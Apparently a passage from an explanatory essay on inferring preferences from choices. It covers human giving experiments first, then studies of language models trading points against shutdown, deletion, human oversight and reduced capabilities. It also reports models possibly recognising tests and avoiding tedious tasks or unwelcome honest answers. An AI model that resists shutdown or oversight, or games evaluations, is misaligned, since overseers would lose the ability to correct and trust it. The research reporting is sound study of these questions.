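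Dana, Weber and Kuang interpret the result as evidence that many people want to appear fair, perhaps to themselves, more than they want a fair outcome. Inattention may explain part of the result. In *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (2014), Zachary Grossman found that 45 per cent of participants stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the payoffs, 25 per cent when they had to click either way, and 3 per cent when they had to click to stay ignorant. Participants may have accepted the default without thinking, or the default may have given them a better excuse, since not asking for information looks less bad than refusing it.

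The basic finding has held up well. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined data from more than 6,500 participants and found that 40 per cent avoided the information when they could. Having that option lowered the rate of altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points. Most people still looked, so the experiments don't show that generosity in general is an illusion.

### Warm glow

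People who give may enjoy the act of giving as well as its result. James Andreoni, whose experiments with John Miller measured how students divided tokens, called this *warm glow* and made it part of a theory of donations in 1989 and 1990. In the notation used for λ, a simple version is:

utility = own payoff + λ × partner's payoff + g × amount given

If the partner receives a dollar for each dollar given, the second and third terms rise together. Someone gives when λ + g is at least 1, and observing more of these gifts would not show how much of the sum is λ. To find that out, an observer needs choices in which the amount given and the amount the partner receives vary separately.

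In *An Experimental Test of Warm Glow Giving*, Crumpler and Grossman (2008) made donations useless to the charity. It would receive $10 in total whatever a participant gave, because the experimenters contributed a dollar less for each dollar donated. Someone who cared only about the charity's income had no reason to give anything. About 57 per cent of participants donated anyway, and the average donation was about 20 per cent of what they had.

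Some participants may have misunderstood the arrangement or thought that the experimenters wanted them to donate. Others may have donated to help the experimenters, who saved a dollar for each dollar donated. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat an ordinary donation as a measure of concern for its recipient.

Warm glow does not explain why people pay to leave a game without being seen, since leaving means missing a chance to enjoy giving. Those people seem to be avoiding the discomfort of refusing. Feeling good about a gift also does not show that the person gave it to get that feeling. A football fan enjoys seeing her team win, but she usually wants the win and not just the enjoyment.

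In one experiment in *Five Studies Testing Two New Egoistic Alternatives to the Empathy-Altruism Hypothesis* (1988), Batson and colleagues told some participants that the woman they had expected to help no longer needed it. Participants who felt empathy were as pleased by this as by helping her. Someone who wanted to feel good about being the helper should have been disappointed.

### What each test can rule out

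Each test removes or changes one possible reason for the sacrifice. The table gives a simple interpretation for a person who was willing to give up 10 points so that a partner would get 20.

| Test | Result | What it counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody will know who gave | She still gives | Giving for others' approval | Self-image, warm glow, a rule |
| She can leave without having to refuse | She stays and gives | Giving to escape pressure or an upsetting sight | Guilt that would follow her out |
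| The partner gets the 20 points another way | She stops giving | Warm glow, a rule to give whatever happens | Wanting him to have the points for some further end |
| The same choice has a different description | She still gives | A response to the wording | Any motive that both descriptions appeal to |

Audiences are hard to remove completely, and no procedure can hide a person's choice from herself. Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1994), in *Preferences, Property Rights, and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, hid people's decisions even from the experimenters, and about two thirds of participants kept the full $10. Some of them might have given if the elaborate secrecy had not suggested that the experimenters expected selfishness.

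A test that changes the means must leave the end unchanged. If the experimenters give the partner the 20 points themselves, a giver who wanted him to have them can keep her 10. But if she thinks he needs 40, she may still give because she cares about him, and an observer who didn't know what she thought would mistake her concern for warm glow. The result therefore depends on what the giver believes about his needs, just as Miriam's wish for a vaccine depends on whether she thinks she is immune.

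A change of framing can also change the available options. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007), John List found that 71 per cent of participants gave something when they could only give or keep money. When they could also take $1 from the other person, 35 per cent gave, and when they could take up to $5, only 10 per cent did, although every gift possible in the first version was still available. Keeping the money may have seemed less mean when participants could also take some, in which case their generosity depended partly on what giving signified alongside the other options.

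People's behaviour can change without a change in their values. Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2012), in *Social Framing Effects: Preferences or Beliefs?*, found that people cooperated more when a game was called the "Community Game" than when the same game was called the "Stock Market Game". The difference disappeared when players moved one after the other, or when only one of them made a decision. The name had apparently changed what players expected from each other rather than what they valued.

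Most of these experiments compare different groups of people, so they estimate how common a motive is without identifying who has it. If sharing falls from 74 to 38 per cent when people can avoid information, we still can't tell which participants shared only because they had that information. To learn about one person, an observer would have to test her in several versions of the experiment, and by the second or third she might guess what the observer was looking for.

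## Trade-off tests on language models

Unlike a person in an experiment, a language model normally begins each new conversation with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can offer it a choice 50 times, change one word, and offer it another 50 times. It is less clear what the model gives up when it forgoes points, because it has no use for them once the conversation ends, whereas people can spend the money they earn in an experiment.

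### Paying to enter a favourite room

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, asked three of Anthropic's Claude models what they would like to talk about, then tested whether the models would give up a reward to do so. They asked the question 100 times in each of three wordings. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mostly named consciousness, understanding and related topics when asked what they would "most like" to discuss, but Opus 4 wrote more often about "liminal spaces" when invited to talk about anything.

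Tagliabue and Dung then placed each model in a virtual building with four rooms, each containing 20 letters to read and answer. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the others had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. They shuffled the rooms and letters between sessions, so a habit of entering room 1 could not explain the results.

In one condition, the models moved freely between rooms. In another, they learned after four letters that entering a room now cost 20 coins for the favourite room, 2 for the criticism room and 10 for each of the others, from a budget of 200. In a third, the models received coins for entering rooms, including 2 for the favourite room and 20 for the criticism room. The table shows the average share of letters that each model read in its favourite room over ten sessions. A model choosing rooms at random would read 25 per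 cent of its letters there.

| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | 19% |

When entering rooms earned coins, Opus 4 still read slightly more letters in its favourite room than in the criticism room (3.6 against 3.3), although each entry to the favourite room earned 18 fewer coins. Sonnet 4 reversed its earlier preference and read 4.6 letters of criticism for every 2.5 on its favourite topics. Sonnet 3.7, which had shown no clear preference earlier, collected 1,150 coins on average, mostly by going in and out of the criticism room.

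Tagliabue and Dung argue that even a 25 per cent share suggests a strong preference when the favourite room costs ten times as much as the cheapest. This is doubtful because the coins bought only entry. Opus 4 finished with at least 128 of its 200 coins in every session with a recorded balance, so it may not have had to give up anything to pay the fees. The shares also appear to include the four letters that models read before the coins were introduced, and Sonnet 4 read only about ten letters per session when rooms paid coins. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they gave the models no reason to save or spend coins, and that models could earn coins without reading.

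Tagliabue and Dung also tested whether the models' descriptions of themselves stayed the same after harmless changes to the prompt. They used a 42-item questionnaire on topics such as autonomy and purpose, with possible scores from 42 to 294. Asking Opus 4 to put its answer in a code block raised its average from 178 to 204, and showing Sonnet 3.7 an unrelated dialogue raised its average from 210 to 253. Within each version of the prompt, the answers mostly agreed with one another. Tagliabue and Dung conclude that the questionnaire does not measure one stable state. They argue that satisfied preferences could indicate welfare if a model is capable of it, but they are uncertain whether either experiment measured welfare.

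### Points against pain, shutdown and deletion

In an earlier study, *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), Keeling, Street and colleagues had nine models choose 1, 2 or 3 and receive that many points. The prompt said that the model's goal was to maximise points, but that choosing 3 would also bring "a momentary feeling of pain", rated from 1 to 10. Avoiding the pain therefore meant giving up at least one point. In another version, the prompt said that choosing 2 would bring pleasure.

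Each of the nine models chose 3 in all 50 runs when the prompt mentioned neither pain nor pleasure. As the pain rating rose, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ switched from mostly taking the points to mostly avoiding the pain. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided it at every level. When Keeling and colleagues replaced the numbers with words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", GPT-4o no longer showed a clear switch. Command R+ switched but went back to taking the points when the pain was "excruciating", which suggests that it had not understood the scale.

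In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) kept the game but replaced pain with things that could happen to an AI system. They tested eight models, with 50 answers at each level from 0 to 10. The table lists some of the switch points, which are the levels at which a model would take the 3 points half the time, based on the fitted curve.

| Result of choosing 3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
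|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less computing capacity | 2.27 | 6.58 | 1.42 | None |
| Restricted capabilities | 6.30 | 5.15 | 4.58 | None |
| Human oversight | 7.34 | 8.45 | 3.83 | None |
| Shutdown | −5.56 | 0.49 | 2.99 | None |
| Deletion | 3.89 | 1.05 | 4.50 | 0.50 |

Opus 4.1 took the points when the deletion level was 0 and gave them up at every higher level. Each threat has its own scale, and level 2 on one may be worse than level 4 on another, so the switch points do not show that Sonnet 4.5 minds losing computing capacity more than being deleted.

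GPT-4o's switch point for shutdown is below zero, which no sensible trade-off could produce. According to the fitted curve, it chose the 3 points only about 10 per cent of the time at level 0, where doing so had no drawback. The model was probably reacting to the word "shutdown" rather than to the level.

Mikaelson and colleagues also offered free time as a bonus for choosing 2. The amount of free time had little or no effect on the choices of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and most of the other models.

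Choices changed significantly with the level in 23 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario. Mikaelson and colleagues count only 5 of these 23 as coherent trade-offs, and find no trade-off in 26 of the 48. Their standard for coherence is strict, because the share of answers choosing 3 must never move in the wrong direction from one level to the next. If a model's true rate of choosing 3 fell from 60 to 55 per cent between two levels, with 50 answers at each, the observed rate would still rise about a quarter of the time. Some combinations that fail the test may therefore reflect steady preferences measured with too few answers.

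A model might also avoid shutdown only to keep earning points. To test this, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that it was the final round, when a model that only maximises points should take all 3 points. They report that the changes in behaviour did not fit a purely strategic explanation, though they collected only 10 answers per level.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Researchers can also have models choose between options with no points attached. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) had models choose between descriptions of outcomes and fitted a utility function to the answers. It reports that the choices of more capable models fit such a function better, and treats this as evidence of emerging value systems. But the answers were only stated preferences and had no consequences.

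In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out whatever they chose. In one experiment, each model chose between a short version of a task and one twice as long. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. Models tended to choose the short version more often when the task was tedious, even when the two kinds of task required the same amount of text. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, this difference correlated at 0.83 with a general measure of capability. Among the nine that do not reason, the correlation was 0.58 and could have been due to chance.

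Wang and colleagues argue that developers are unlikely to have trained this aversion into models on purpose, because they want models to do tedious work. The researchers use "preference" to mean a stable tendency to choose one option over another, and take no position on whether models have experiences.

In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. They tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Based on the fitted scores, a model would pick such a question over an otherwise similar one about 14 per cent of the time. Nearly every model's favourites were what Wang and colleagues call "leisure" questions, which they created by working backwards from what models wrote when free to write anything. These questions were machine-written, while the other 180 came from Quora users. The models also preferred well-written questions, so they may have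 chosen the leisure questions partly for their style.

The order of the options also affected the models' choices. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and estimated its effect separately. On the question-choosing task, 6 of the 20 models had a bias strong enough to make them choose one position at least 76 per cent of the time when the options were equally attractive. More capable models contradicted themselves less often, but on a set of professional tasks this trend was no longer significant when models with strong position biases were excluded.

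Developers have begun to run similar tests. According to Wang and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards (its reports on new models) for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos include revealed preferences over tasks. The tests cover only Claude models and five dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, difficulty, agency and urgency.

A forced choice can make indifference look like a preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) therefore lets models answer "Equal" or "Depends" when they face a dilemma, leaves those answers out of the ranking and reports how common they are. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) uses logits, the scores a model computes for each possible next word. If the model answers with a single word, the difference between the two options' logits gives the log odds of choosing one over the other. Under softmax choice, these log odds equal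 β times the difference in utility. Researchers can measure a weak preference this way without collecting hundreds of answers, though the logits don't show what the preference is based on.

### From choices to other behaviour

If a model ranks one outcome above another, it might work harder to bring the preferred one about. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this with seven models in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They fitted utilities to each model's choices between outcomes, most of which involved saving the lives of particular groups of people or animals. These utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held back for testing.

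Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Three other language models judged pairs of entries, in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes. The table shows, for each change to the prompt, how often the entry written with that change won, excluding ties.

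| Change in the prompt | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| An outcome the model ranks high, instead of one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| An appeal to do well, instead of none | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist", instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome, instead of no outcome | 40.5% |

A preferred outcome made no reliable difference to the quality of the work, even when the gap in utility was large. The other three results show that the models could vary their quality and that the judges could detect it. The prompt also set no penalty for writing well, so even a weak concern for the outcome should have improved the work.

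Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these utilities are not incentives, and that a disturbing ranking is not necessarily a safety concern. They add that one might suppose the models also lack the feelings that accompany such motives in people. The models may not have believed in the sponsor, although the harmful outcomes affected their work without any more proof. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models available. They also cite work by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

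*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' answers with how they play games. It estimates from the answers the weight a model gives to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. It then uses these estimates to predict play in the last round of each game, where there are no later moves to plan for. The most consistent mismatch was in the model's own payoff, while the effects on partners and the environment varied by model and game. A trade-off weight estimated from a model's answers may therefore poorly predict how it divides points in play.

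*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares the general principles that models state with their decisions in detailed scenarios, and calls those decisions revealed preferences. Wang and colleagues object that a model told it controls a runaway trolley is still answering a hypothetical question. Their own design avoids this problem because the chosen task is real work for the model, whether or not the model minds doing it.

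### Whether points are a reward to the model

In the games used by Keeling and Mikaelson, a model that chooses 3 may just be following instructions, since the prompt gives it the goal of maximising points. If so, a model that chooses 2 gives up compliance with the user's request rather than something it wants. Keeling and colleagues suggest that some models always put points before pleasure because they were trained to be helpful, and that some always avoid pain because they were trained to be harmless. When the pain was "extremely intense", Claude 3 Opus usually refused to play, which resembles a constraint more than a trade-off. In one case it refused because it would not encourage self-harm "even hypothetically".

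Tagliabue and Dung's results provide a partial reply. They told the models only that they were agents reading letters, and some models still gave up favourite topics for coins, so explicit instructions aren't necessary for this trade-off. But a model trained on many games and tasks could take a coin counter as an implied goal. Sonnet 3.7 wrote that its coin collecting showed it could "effectively optimize for specific goals". Tagliabue and Dung respond that if coins were all that mattered, every model would have maximised them. Opus 4 often did not, and in one session it stopped entering rooms to avoid accumulating more. That is evidence that something weighed against collecting coins, though it could have been a learned idea of how a thoughtful assistant should behave.

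A model may also be reproducing what people would do. Keeling and colleagues describe a sceptical reading on which a model represents how strongly pain motivates people and uses this to imitate them, without being motivated itself. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) told models that people had chosen, for example, 28 "Tenits" over 26 "Tanas". This choice doesn't show which currency people prefer, because they may have chosen Tenits only because the number was larger. The models still favoured the currency that people had chosen, but did so less when it meant giving up more. Choices that depend on how much a model must give up can therefore come from imitating a preference that people never had.

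The model could also be imitating a particular character. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) searched two models for a pattern of internal activity that predicts which task the model will choose. In one of them, Gemma-3-27B, strengthening or weakening this pattern changed the choice. A pattern found while the model acted as a helpful assistant also predicted and steered its choices when it played other characters, including an evil one with largely opposite preferences. So the choices have an identifiable internal cause that several roles share. But a model that plays roles well would need to track what its current character prefers, and the pattern might be how it does this.

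Tagliabue and Dung think role-playing would tend to make behaviour less coherent across situations, so they treat the coherence they found as some evidence that the models were not role-playing. This argument is weak if a model plays the same role throughout, which could happen when every session begins with the same instructions.

Finally, the model may recognise a test and give the answer it thinks the researchers want. Wang and colleagues consider this less of a threat to their experiments than to most, because a choice between, say, a retail task and a manufacturing one has no obviously right answer. The shutdown game is more vulnerable, since a model could easily guess that researchers are checking whether it resists shutdown. In Tagliabue and Dung's pilot tests, Opus 4 often suggested that it was being tested. It did not say so in the main experiment, for which Tagliabue and Dung had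 changed the letters, but it could have suspected a test without mentioning it.

### What a consistent switch point would show

Suppose a model values each point at v and counts each level of a threat as a loss of c. If it chooses by softmax, and we leave out option 1, then:

P(choosing 3) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (v − c × level)))

The model takes the points half the time when the threat level is v/c. A switch point of 4 therefore means that four levels of the threat matter as much to the model as one point. Unlike the estimate of the value of sharing in the detour game, this estimate does not depend on β, because the researchers varied the threat level and saw where the choices changed.

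Keeling and colleagues and Mikaelson and colleagues always set the forgone reward at one point, so neither group tested how the formula's switch point changes with that reward. If choosing 3 earned 4 points instead of 3, avoiding the threat would mean giving up two points, and the switch point should double from 4 to 8. A model with a rule such as "avoid anything rated 5 or higher" would still switch between 4 and 5. This rule would also produce Claude Sonnet 4.5's sharp change in choices at a switch point of 4.50 for deletion. Mikaelson and colleagues interpret that result as the model weighing the risk of deletion against points, but their data cannot distinguish the two explanations.

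If the switch point changed with the number of points, the model would be weighing one against the other, at least in this game. Researchers could then remove the sentence that sets the goal, rename the points, reverse the scale so that 10 is harmless, or let the model exchange its points for something it has chosen in other tests. If values are dispositions, a trade-off that persisted through all these changes would be much better evidence of a value than one that depended on the original prompt.

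If a language model gives up a reward to avoid deletion, that does not show that it cares about avoiding deletion for its own sake. It might be protecting its ability to finish the task, or consistently playing a character that fears deletion. The choice also does not show that the model feels anything. Keeling and colleagues point out that animal researchers infer feelings from trade-offs partly because animals' bodies and nervous systems resemble ours in relevant ways. They argue that the inference is weaker for language models, and that even a representation of pain that motivated a model might involve no experience.

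### Inverse reinforcement learning on a model's outputs

Developers train many language models with a reward function, so an observer might use IRL to reconstruct it from what a model writes. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) tries this with a maximum-margin method, which looks for feature weights that make the model's own behaviour score higher than any alternative by as wide a margin as possible. Like other forms of IRL, the method can't recover a training goal that no feature represents.

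*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) also describes IRL as a way to make such rewards easier to interpret. It proposes checking them against psychologists' models of how people infer one another's goals.

A reward reconstructed in this way may differ from what the model's choices suggest. A common training method rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving too far from its earlier version. If training fully succeeds, then for any one prompt:

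reward of an answer = k × log(probability after training / probability before) + a constant

Here k is the strength of the penalty. If training raises the probability of answer A from 10 to 30 per cent and lowers that of answer B from 40 to 20 per cent, the reward for A must exceed the reward for B by k × log 6, or about 1.8k. An observer who saw only the trained model and assumed softmax choice with β = 1/k would estimate the difference at k × log 1.5, or about 0.4k. This estimate is too low because the model strongly favoured B before training.

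The comparison requires access to the model before this training, which developers of commercial models rarely provide. Wang and colleagues had no such access, so they could not test whether each preference they found came from the original training on text or from later training.
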